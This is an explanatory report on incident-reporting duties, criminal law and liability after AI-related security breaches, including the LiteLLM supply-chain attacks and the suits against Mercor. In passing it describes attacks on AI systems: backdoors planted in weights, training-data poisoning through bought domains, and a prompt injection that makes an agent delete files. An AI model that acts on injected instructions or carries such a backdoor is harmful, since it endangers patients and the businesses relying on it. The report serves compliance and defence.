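The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk, so an archive of medical messages like Larkfield's needs strong protection. The NIS2 directive goes further by requiring organisations to manage their backups, access controls and suppliers' security, and by making senior managers responsible for approving these measures. It applies mainly to organisations with at least 50 staff in sectors such as health care, energy and cloud services. With a dozen clinics, Larkfield would probably be covered if it were in the EU. Tested backups and a lock file for packages would help it show that it complied. Each EU country implements NIS2 through its own law, so the details vary.

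Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoning of their training data and of the pre-trained models they build on. High-risk systems include tools for choosing job applicants and AI that controls the safety of some regulated products. This duty was to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company with poor defences against poisoning could still break the GDPR or NIS2 if that weakness exposed personal data or an essential service.

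Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. Larkfield fine-tunes a small open model, so this rule does not affect it.

The US has no general federal law on computer security. Health care companies must follow the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and many states require reasonable protection of personal data. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January.

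| Law | Security duties | Reporting duties |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | In force |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | In force through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | From 11 December 2027 | Since 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Same dates |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Since 2 August 2025 |
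| SEC rules for US-listed companies | Yearly disclosure of how the company manages cyber risk | Since December 2023 |
| CIRCIA, for US critical infrastructure | None | Waiting for the final rule |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |

### What has to be reported in the EU

NIS2 requires organisations to report significant incidents, meaning those that have caused or could cause severe disruption, severe financial loss or considerable damage to other people. The organisation must send the national cybersecurity authority or its incident response team a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that notice.

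The GDPR covers any security breach that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. An organisation has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The 72 hours begin when the organisation is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, so it has a short time to investigate an alert before they start. It can report what it knows by the deadline and add the rest later.

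The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September, their manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security. An attack that puts malicious code into a product, or could do so, counts as severe. The first two deadlines are the same as under NIS2. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, and a month after the 72-hour notice for a severe incident.

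Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The consultation notice in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) and the law firm Latham & Watkins both give August 2026 as the starting date, but this older guidance may be out of date. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates, which make more sense because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have also moved to those dates.

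Some other EU deadlines may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing 96 hours for GDPR reports and requiring them only when the risk to people is high. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that EU governments had agreed a negotiating position on the package, which The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) points out that existing obligations have not yet changed, so the 72-hour deadline still applied in December 2026.

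The UK also gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach, and operators of essential services have the same time to report a serious incident. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed requiring a warning within 24 hours and covering more IT suppliers, so a company with British customers should check how much of it is in force.

### What has to be reported in the US

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule gives US companies listed on US stock exchanges four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They can't unreasonably delay that decision. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the rule, so companies should check the current version of Form 8-K, the form for these disclosures.

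The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its deadlines don't bind anyone until CISA's final rule takes effect. Organisations will then have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its September target. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule for White House review on 1 October, with who must report still undecided. The review was still under way on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The Act specifically includes unauthorised access through a supply-chain compromise, so it could cover an attack like those on LiteLLM.

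*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes upcoming rules that would give US government contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving certain sensitive government information.

Every US state has its own law on telling people about stolen personal data. California and New York require notice within 30 days of discovery, while some states require only that it be sent without unreasonable delay. The laws also define personal data differently. In California, an email address with the password to an online account counts, but a name and a work email address alone do not.

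SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover far fewer companies. SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

### One theft and its deadlines

Suppose Brennick, the company whose model summarises medical records, has an office in Berlin and shares listed in New York. It runs the model as an online service for German and American hospitals and sells a small program that hospitals install on their own computers. A malicious package gets into Brennick's build pipeline.

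At 10:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, an engineer finds the package. By 14:00 the team knows that it has stolen cloud keys and that the latest release of the installed program contains it. At 16:00 on Tuesday, the team learns from the logs that someone used the keys to copy two databases, one with the email addresses and passwords of hospital staff and the other with patients' records. On Wednesday the team finds that the model's checksum does not match the saved copy. On Thursday the directors decide that the incident is material to investors.

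| Rule | What starts the clock | Who must be told | Deadline | What to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Monday 14:00: Brennick knows the incident is significant | Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI | Tuesday 14:00, Thursday 14:00, and a month after the Thursday notice | First, whether it suspects an attack and effects abroad; then severity and technical evidence; finally the cause and repairs |
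| Cyber Resilience Act | Monday 14:00: Brennick knows its product contains malicious code | The BSI and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, through one website; also users | Same times for the authorities | Where it sells the product, what happened, and what users can do |
| GDPR, staff accounts | Tuesday 16:00: Brennick knows someone copied the data | Berlin's data protection authority; also staff, if the risk to them is high | Friday 16:00 for the authority; staff without undue delay | Kinds and numbers of people and records, likely harm, measures taken, a contact |
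| GDPR, patients' records | Tuesday 16:00 | The German hospitals | Without undue delay | What the hospitals need for their own reports |
| SEC | Thursday: the directors decide the incident is material | Investors, through Form 8-K | Wednesday 16 December | Nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business |
| California and New York breach laws | Tuesday: Brennick discovers the theft of account details | Staff who live there, and state officials where required | 7 January 2027 for staff | What happened, which data, and how to respond |
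| HIPAA | Tuesday: Brennick discovers the theft of patients' records | The American hospitals | Without unreasonable delay, and by 6 February 2027 | Which patients, and what the hospitals need for their notices |

Brennick reports the breach of the staff accounts itself because it decides how to use that data. It processes the patients' records only on the hospitals' behalf, so the German hospitals have to report the theft of those records to their own authorities within 72 hours of Brennick telling them. A hospital's contract may also set a much shorter deadline, and Brennick should not plan to use the full 60 days that HIPAA allows.

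A regulator could easily dispute the times in the table. It might argue that the engineer's discovery on Monday morning was enough to start the NIS2 clock, or that Brennick should have discovered the stolen records before Tuesday. HIPAA counts a breach as discovered on the first day the company would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Brennick should therefore keep a log of what it knew and when, and send the 24-hour warning early if there is any doubt, since that warning requires very little information.

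Brennick should include the altered checksum in Thursday's reports to the BSI, even though it does not yet know the cause. It could write that the checksum does not match and that it has stopped using the model while it investigates. Writing that there is "no evidence" of tampering would be misleading, because a changed checksum is evidence, though an innocent conversion could also explain it. One person should compare all the reports before they go out, because investors and hospitals will notice if Brennick gives them different accounts.

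Nobody in this example needs to file under the AI-specific laws, because Brennick has not trained a frontier model and the duties for high-risk systems have not started. If CIRCIA's final rule covers Brennick, it could face another 72-hour deadline after a later incident.

### Incidents that may not need a report

**Altered weights.** Suppose an intruder edits Larkfield's weights but takes nothing, and an engineer restores the original file before the model harms anyone. If Larkfield were in the US, it might not have to tell any authority. State breach laws mostly cover cases where someone obtains personal data, and California's SB 53 applies only to frontier developers. Even for them, unauthorised changes to weights, or theft of them, count as a critical safety incident only if they result in death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy a frontier model without triggering that part of SB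 53. New York's amended law largely follows California's, so the result there would probably be the same.

In the EU, it depends on what else Larkfield can show. The GDPR covers altered personal data as well as stolen data, so the 300 doctored answers in the earlier example would be a breach even if nobody had copied the archive. It is less clear whether an edit to the weights alone would be a breach. The EU's privacy regulators concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data may still contain some of it, but an intruder could change a few weights without altering any personal data. Under NIS2, Larkfield would have to decide whether the edit could have caused severe disruption or considerable harm. An edit to a model that advises patients could probably meet that test, while an edit to one that sorts invoices might not.

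The rule is clearer for cloud providers. A 2024 EU regulation on NIS2 treats an incident as significant if a suspected attack compromises the integrity of data connected with the service. A company that sells access to its model online may count as a cloud provider, and the model's weights are data. Brennick would therefore have good reason to report the changed checksum even if nobody had stolen anything.

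The AI Act will not close the gap for most companies, because its definition of a serious incident for high-risk systems depends on harm, such as serious injury or an infringement of fundamental rights. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models go further in practice, because the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets a five-day limit for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights.

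**Stolen computing power** usually does not trigger a reporting duty by itself. Brennick's $12,000 bill for stolen AI usage would not matter much to investors, and no personal data is involved if the thief used only the provider's models. For cloud providers, the NIS2 regulation sets a financial threshold of €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. At Sysdig's worst-case rate of about $46,000 a day, a thief would need well over a week to reach €500,000, though a startup could reach 5% of its turnover much sooner.

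The bill may still be the first sign of an incident that Larkfield must report, so it should find out what else the stolen key gave access to before deciding that it has only lost money.

A company that uses a compromised **free software** package still has to report its own breach, whoever wrote the package. The Cyber Resilience Act separately requires the manufacturer to report, but it doesn't cover volunteers who publish code without making money from it. Foundations that support free software have lighter duties, which begin with the Act's main rules in December 2027, and regulators can't fine them for failing to comply.

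LiteLLM is free to download, but the company behind it also sells a paid version, so the company probably counts as a manufacturer. The October attack happened less than six weeks after the reporting duty began. If the Act applied, the company had until about 13:00 UTC on 22 October, a day after it learned of the malicious release, to send its first warning. Outsiders would not normally know whether it did, because these reports are not public. If volunteers had run the project, nobody would have had to send a warning on its behalf.

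### Computer crimes and the TeamPCP arrests

Criminal law covers more of these attacks than reporting law does. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits taking information from a computer without authorisation and deliberately damaging one. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Editing someone else's model weights to plant a backdoor fits that definition well, even if the intruder takes no personal data and injures no one.

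LLMjacking can also be an offence under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits using a computer without authorisation to commit fraud. That provision excludes cases where the offender gained only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year, but Brennick's $12,000 bill is above the limit. Selling stolen passwords or keys can be a separate offence. A 2013 directive requires EU countries to prohibit similar conduct, including altering data without permission and supplying tools for such attacks. The UK's Computer Misuse Act is also broad enough to cover unauthorised changes to a model.

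Some attacks on AI are harder to classify. The US Act covers sending "information, code, or command" that intentionally causes damage. That seems wide enough to include emailing an injected prompt that makes Larkfield's agent delete files, even though the sender never logs in to Larkfield's systems. It is less clear what crime an attacker commits by buying an expired web domain and filling it with poisoned text for AI developers to collect, because the attacker owns the domain and changes only its content. Prosecutors would have to argue that the attacker intentionally damaged models trained on the text.

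The best-known prosecution so far is for ordinary criminal offences. On 26 August 2026 Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. Police accuse them of belonging to TeamPCP, the group blamed for the March attack on LiteLLM. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police call both men "principal participants" and allege that the group paid them in cryptocurrency.

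The younger man faces eight charges and the older man six. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports that both are charged with modifying data without authorisation and with possessing and supplying data for use in computer offences. The younger man is also charged with dealing with at least $100,000 in proceeds of crime and with refusing to comply with an order, which Martin says was to hand over device passwords. The younger man's charges carry maximum sentences of between three and 20 years. The older man's carry maximums of up to five years, so the 20-year maximum probably comes from the money charge. Possession and supply offences are useful in a case like this because prosecutors don't have to trace everything that happened at each victim.

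Police say the attack potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, with over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data stolen. They estimate that repairs have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is several hundred thousand dollars per organisation, which is high but plausible compared with the insurers' figures for smaller companies. Police did not explain how they calculated the estimate, and the "potentially compromised" organisations may include some that lost nothing. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* names one victim, Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency, which suggested that the attack did little damage.

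In the press conference transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), an FBI representative called the younger man the group's alleged leader. Asked about this, the Australian commander, Graeme Marshall, said only that police would allege that both men were members. He said the arrests were the first in the investigation and that police had seized 100 terabytes of data from one address. The FBI representative added that investigators were looking at other people in several countries. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges.

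The arrests did not protect LiteLLM's users for long, since an unidentified attacker struck again in October. They also leave the attacks of 2025 unsolved. Help Net Security quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, as writing that nothing suggests TeamPCP was behind the original attack on the Nx packages or Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading malware that the group later copied.

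Marshall said that an arrest like this is rare in Australia because the suspects are usually abroad. He credited information from security companies, which had prompted the investigation in April. A victim can go to the police even when no law requires a report. A police report doesn't replace a report to a regulator, whose deadline keeps running while the police investigate.

### Does AI need its own reporting rules?

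The main argument for AI-specific rules concerns altered models. No confirmed case of criminals planting a backdoor in an organisation's model has become public, but many victims would have had no duty to report one, so it is hard to tell how far the lack of public cases reflects a lack of attacks. Reports would also help insurers and companies like Brennick, which have no reliable figure for how often these incidents happen.

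An ordinary breach report may also miss problems that spread through a shared model. If someone plants a backdoor in a popular open model, thousands of companies may build on it before anyone is hurt. Those companies need to know which version is affected and whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor. A form that covers only the number of people whose data leaked would not collect that information.

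There is also a case against requiring a separate report for AI incidents. Most known attacks on AI systems start with a stolen key, a malicious package or an unpatched server, which general cybersecurity law already covers. Companies also already face many reporting deadlines. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that officials had given a lot of attention to fitting the new CIRCIA rule in with existing ones. A separate AI report would work against that effort, and the same few engineers would probably have to write it on the first day while trying to contain the attack.

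Mandatory reporting would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack sooner. FutureSearch and Upwind reported the malware voluntarily, and both times PyPI quarantined it within three hours of its release, long before a 24-hour reporting deadline would have passed. A company also cannot report a backdoor it hasn't noticed, even if the law requires it to report incidents.

The argument for using general law seems stronger for ordinary companies, provided that regulators change the forms. CISA has just added questions about attackers' methods to its voluntary form, based on a standard catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK. CISA could also ask whether the intruder could change a model or its training data, and whether the victim has compared the files with trusted copies. Larkfield could answer both questions in a few minutes, and such answers would begin to show how common tampering is.

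That would still miss incidents that fall below every reporting threshold. This may be acceptable for a company like Larkfield, since a duty to report every changed file would produce many reports of failed downloads and innocent conversions. The gap is harder to defend for the most capable models, or for open models that thousands of companies use. It would be reasonable to require their developers to report any confirmed theft of the weights or unauthorised change to them, whether or not it has injured anyone. California could do this for frontier models by removing a few words from SB 53's definition. Popular open models from smaller developers would need a different test, perhaps based on how many companies use them.

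## Answering claims from people harmed by an incident

A company can report a data breach on time and still owe money to the people whose data it lost. These people usually sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. They have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

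Suppose Larkfield installed the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, and an intruder used a stolen cloud key to copy 9,000 patients' messages. The patients would sue Larkfield, because nobody knows who the intruder is.

### Did the company owe a duty?

Larkfield could hardly deny owing its patients some duty of care, since it collected their medical details and chose where to keep them. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that stores workers' personal data on an internet-connected system must take reasonable care to protect it. Georgia's highest court took a different view a year later, finding no such duty when a state agency mistakenly emailed out a spreadsheet of Social Security numbers.

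It is harder to show that a supplier owed a duty to someone it never dealt with. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, had two breaches in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a proposed class action (a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position) filed on 17 November. The plaintiff, Michal Komorski, gave his driving licence to Uber, but he is suing only Fireworks, which he says controlled access to the storage that held it. He therefore has to persuade the court that Fireworks owed a duty to its customer's drivers.

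### Was installing the update unreasonable?

The law asks what a reasonable company would have done with what it knew at the time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose waiting a day before installing updates would cost Larkfield $2,000 a year and remove a 1% annual chance of a $500,000 loss to patients. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, which is more than the cost of waiting, so Larkfield should wait. But if the delay also left known flaws open for longer, at an expected cost of $4,000, waiting would cost $6,000 in total and installing at once would be reasonable. Nobody has reliable figures for these risks, so each side would probably bring an expert.

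Larkfield could point out that many other LiteLLM users had not pinned a version either. Following common practice helps a defendant, but the defendant can still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

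A company caught by the March attack has a fairly good defence for the installation itself, because the release came from the real project's account and there was no warning at first. By October, the same defence would be weaker, because LiteLLM's users had already seen one attack and PyPI had advised waiting three days.

Claimants can more easily challenge what happened next. If Larkfield's key could open six years of messages when the gateway needed none of them, or still worked two days after the public warning, Larkfield would have to defend that too. LiteLLM's own position looks worse than its users', because it has admitted that it never revoked the exposed master key.

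Alerts may not protect a defendant if they are set to detect the wrong activity. According to Komorski's complaint, Uber had switched on alerts for the storage at Fireworks, but none went off because the intruder used credentials that Fireworks had validated.

The EU's top court ruled in December 2023 that an organisation sued under the GDPR must prove its security was appropriate. The case concerned a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. The court added that a successful hack does not by itself prove the security was inadequate.

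### Does the criminal's act break the chain?

A claimant first has to show that the harm would not have happened without the company's mistake. This is easy to prove for Larkfield's failure to use a lock file, because a lock file would have kept version 1.107.0 off its gateway. Other mistakes may have made no difference. If Larkfield had failed to require two-factor authentication for staff logins, that would not have helped a thief who used a cloud key that needed no login.

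Defendants also argue that the criminal, not the company, caused the harm. A crime nobody could have expected can break the chain of causation, but a crime that the neglected precaution was meant to prevent usually does not. For example, a security guard who leaves a door unlocked cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. The court in *Dittman* reasoned similarly about hackers. This defence is therefore weak in most data theft cases, though it might help a company attacked through a flaw that nobody knew about.

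Tracing an individual's loss to the incident is often a bigger obstacle. If someone takes out a loan in a patient's name a year later, they may have got the patient's Social Security number from one of several other breaches. The claim is stronger if the fraudster used information only Larkfield held, such as details from a message to the clinic.

### Is a risk of future misuse enough?

Most people whose data is stolen never find out whether anyone used it. To sue in a US federal court, they need standing, which requires a concrete injury. Negligence has a separate harm requirement, and a claimant can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

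*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is the main Supreme Court decision. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages. The misleading alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. A risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, but it justifies damages only if the risk has already caused some separate harm, such as distress.

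Lower courts have had to decide when people whose data was stolen can sue. In October 2025 a federal appeals court let only two of four people continue suing Elephant Insurance over stolen driving licence numbers, because those two people's numbers had appeared on the dark web. Bloomberg Law's *Episource Data Breach Class Action Gets Significantly Narrowed* (2026) reports that in January a California judge dismissed many of the 23 named plaintiffs for lack of jurisdiction in a suit over a breach affecting more than 5.4 million people. Claims against many of Episource's customers also failed, because the court had no authority over those companies.

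Minor annoyances may not be enough to support a claim either. A Michigan federal judge permanently dismissed a negligence suit by patients who blamed a 2025 breach at Arbor Associates for an increase in spam calls, according to Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good*.

Claimants who get past these obstacles may still recover little. Accellion, a software supplier, is being sued over a breach that spread to many of its customers. The judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action only for nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong but isn't based on the size of the loss. According to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*, the plaintiffs then hired a new damages expert, but the judge refused to change the order.

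These limits on standing do not apply in the same way in state courts, so a claim dismissed in federal court may continue in a state court. Some laws also set minimum damages, but plaintiffs in federal court must still show a concrete injury. Komorski relies partly on an Illinois law on driving licence data, which he says allows at least $250 per violation. California's privacy law allows roughly $100 to $800 per person when poor security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data.

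In the EU, the Bulgarian ruling allows compensation for a well-founded fear that someone will misuse stolen data. The person has to prove the fear and its effects, but can claim before any fraud occurs.

### What happened at Mercor

Mercor, a recruiter whose experts help train AI models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it was one of the victims of the LiteLLM attack. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), Mercor was the first organisation to confirm officially that TeamPCP's campaign had affected it.

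The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the group published samples that appeared to include Slack data and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. How Lapsus$ got the data was unclear, though researchers at Wiz thought TeamPCP had begun working with the group.

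Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation on 25 June. Its letter to affected experts, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), offered two years of credit monitoring. The company's account is much narrower than that of the attackers and the people suing, and no court has yet decided between the two accounts.

| Question | Mercor's account | What attackers, plaintiffs or press reports say |
|---|---|---|
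| How did the intruder get in? | Through malware in LiteLLM | Reportedly with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service for private network access |
| When? | Between 24 and 30 March | On or about 24 March, or after an attack on LiteLLM on 27 March |
| What did the intruder take? | Sensitive data on some experts; very limited customer data; no employee data | About 4 terabytes: 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents |
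| How many people? | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 |
| Has anyone misused the data? | No evidence of fraud | Lapsus$ reportedly put it up for auction |

The attack on LiteLLM began on 24 March, but ComplianceHub.Wiki dates it to the 27th, as does a complaint described by The Next Web (2026). The mistake probably comes from the attack on Telnyx, which TechInformed lists under the 27th. An investigator who started with the logs for the 27th would miss the first three days of the LiteLLM intrusion. Mercor's letter also mistakenly calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy better.

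Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported the pause on 6 April, and Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor was not counting Meta. Losing Meta does not seem to have put off investors. By July Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

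### The suits against Mercor

Contractors began suing Mercor in California on 1 April, the day after it confirmed the breach. By 23 April it faced at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. HR Dive reports that the claims include negligence, breach of an implied contract, invasion of privacy, unjust enrichment (keeping money that a company should in fairness return) and unfair competition.

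Lisa Gill's suit puts the number of people affected at more than 40,000, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, but HR Dive found the number given as "over 100" in court documents. The lower figure probably reflects a legal threshold, because a federal law that allows many class actions into federal court requires at least 100 class members.

Gill alleges that Mercor did not use multi-factor authentication, encrypt sensitive data, limit access to it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. Even if all of this is true, some of these failures may not have caused the theft. Changing passwords every few months would not stop someone who used a stolen credential within days. Encryption helps little if the stolen credential also gives access to the decrypted data.

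Monitoring and access limits look more important. Copying 4 terabytes in six days would require an average speed of almost 8 megabytes a second. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access for about six days. Its lawyers could answer that a company storing thousands of video interviews routinely moves large files, so the copying may not have stood out.

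NaTivia Esson, another contractor, says she gave Mercor a tax form with her personal details each time she took on new work, from March 2025 to March 2026. That could help her show that Mercor had a duty to protect the data. She expects to spend time and money guarding against identity theft, but courts have been less willing to accept this as an injury when the risk of theft is speculative.

In a later suit, *Ananthula v. Mercor*, filed on 21 April, the plaintiffs object to Mercor's AI scoring of workers as well as the theft, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that filed the suit. They argue that the scoring created employment profiles people could not properly see or correct, and they rely partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the same law as in *TransUnion*.

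### The Texas complaint against LiteLLM's maker and Delve

Heidi White and Kristen Beltran brought the widest case in a federal court in Texas. Their amended complaint of 5 April names Mercor, LiteLLM's maker Berrie AI, the compliance company Delve and ten unidentified AI companies. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes it in detail.

The plaintiffs allege that Delve produced at least 494 fake compliance reports from identical templates, with the auditors' conclusions written before customers supplied any evidence. LiteLLM obtained two widely used security certifications, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, through Delve and displayed them to users. The plaintiffs also allege that monitoring software captured contractors' screens, which sometimes showed other companies' secrets, and that Mercor supplied this material to the unidentified companies for training AI models. Mercor has called the allegations against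 it speculative and says it complies with the law.

Mercor was not Delve's customer, so to succeed against Delve the plaintiffs still need to show that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates when it chose the software. They also need to show that an honest audit would have made a difference. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner, and an auditor might well have approved of running one. But a good auditor could still have objected to a long-lived token in the build pipeline.

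The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they were owed a duty of care. In 1992 California's highest court held that auditors generally owe no duty of care in negligence to outsiders who rely on their reports, though it allowed some claims for false statements. Texas law also limits who can sue over careless professional information. The plaintiffs would have a stronger claim if they could prove deliberate fabrication rather than carelessness.

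After the breach, LiteLLM dropped Delve and said it would get new certificates through another company, Vanta. The plaintiffs treat this as an admission that the old certificates were inadequate. Federal evidence rules generally stop claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The rules do not give the same protection to LiteLLM's published account of an old mistake, such as the unrevoked key.

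### Will the cases go to arbitration?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have reported a ruling that combines the Mercor breach suits, dismisses them or sends them to arbitration. The press may have missed some orders, so each case's docket is a more reliable source for its current status.

Arbitration may limit how many of the cases reach a jury. ClaimsHero, a law firm recruiting claimants, says Mercor's contract requires workers to take disputes to JAMS, a private arbitration service. The firm plans to bring many individual claims at once, which can put pressure on a company because it often has to pay most of the fees for each case. Morse (2026), in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, reports that in a separate dispute, Mercor asked a Texas judge in June to send a worker's claim to arbitration.

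Recent rulings depend on whether people agreed to arbitrate. In November 2026 a federal appeals court refused to send a suit against LendingTree to arbitration because the design of the company's websites had prevented users from properly agreeing to the terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. That court's decisions bind the California judges handling the Mercor suits. But Law360's *Kroll Can Arbitrate Some Data Claims, Ax Others, Judge Says* reports that a Texas magistrate judge recommended arbitration for FTX customers suing Kroll over a 2023 breach.

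A signed work contract is usually better evidence of agreement than a link on a web page, so many Mercor contractors may have to arbitrate. People who only applied for work may not have signed one. Berrie AI and Delve were not parties to the contracts, so they might struggle to enforce them.

Federal judges can also combine similar suits. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2025) considered a request to combine 41 cases about data stolen from Salesforce's customers. Salesforce has since asked a judge in the California court hearing the Mercor suits to dismiss the claims against it. The hearing is set for 29 October 2026. The decision could show how that court treats a software supplier when criminals steal data from its customers.

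### When an altered model harms someone

An altered model can injure people without any data leaving the company. Suppose an intruder changes Larkfield's model so that it tells some patients to double a dose, and one of them ends up in hospital. The patient has a clear physical injury and so would have standing to sue. The parties would dispute whether Larkfield should have detected the change and whether staff should have read the reply before it was sent.

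Larkfield could not avoid liability simply by blaming the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case involved no intruder, so Larkfield would have an extra argument, but it would still have to show that it had taken reasonable care.

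A patient who loses $300 through a fake payment link has a weaker negligence claim because of the economic loss rule. Consumer law, data protection law or the patient's contract with Larkfield may provide a better basis for a claim.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Injured people in the EU will soon be able to claim compensation without proving carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The older rules still cover earlier products, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring an earlier product under the new directive. Each EU country must write the directive into its own law, and an injured person will normally sue under that law.

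The directive treats **software as a product**, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. A company that develops software for its own use can also count as its manufacturer, so Larkfield might be liable for the model it fine-tuned. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is responsible for defects the code causes there.

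**A security flaw can be a defect.** A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer is usually not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot use that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe.

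Suppose an intruder exploits such a flaw in a new version of Brennick's software and changes the model so that it leaves drug allergies out of its summaries. A patient in Berlin receives penicillin and suffers a severe reaction. The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that Brennick was careless. As long as a defect contributed to the harm, Brennick would have to pay the patient in full, even though the intruder also played a part. It could then try to recover the money from the intruder.

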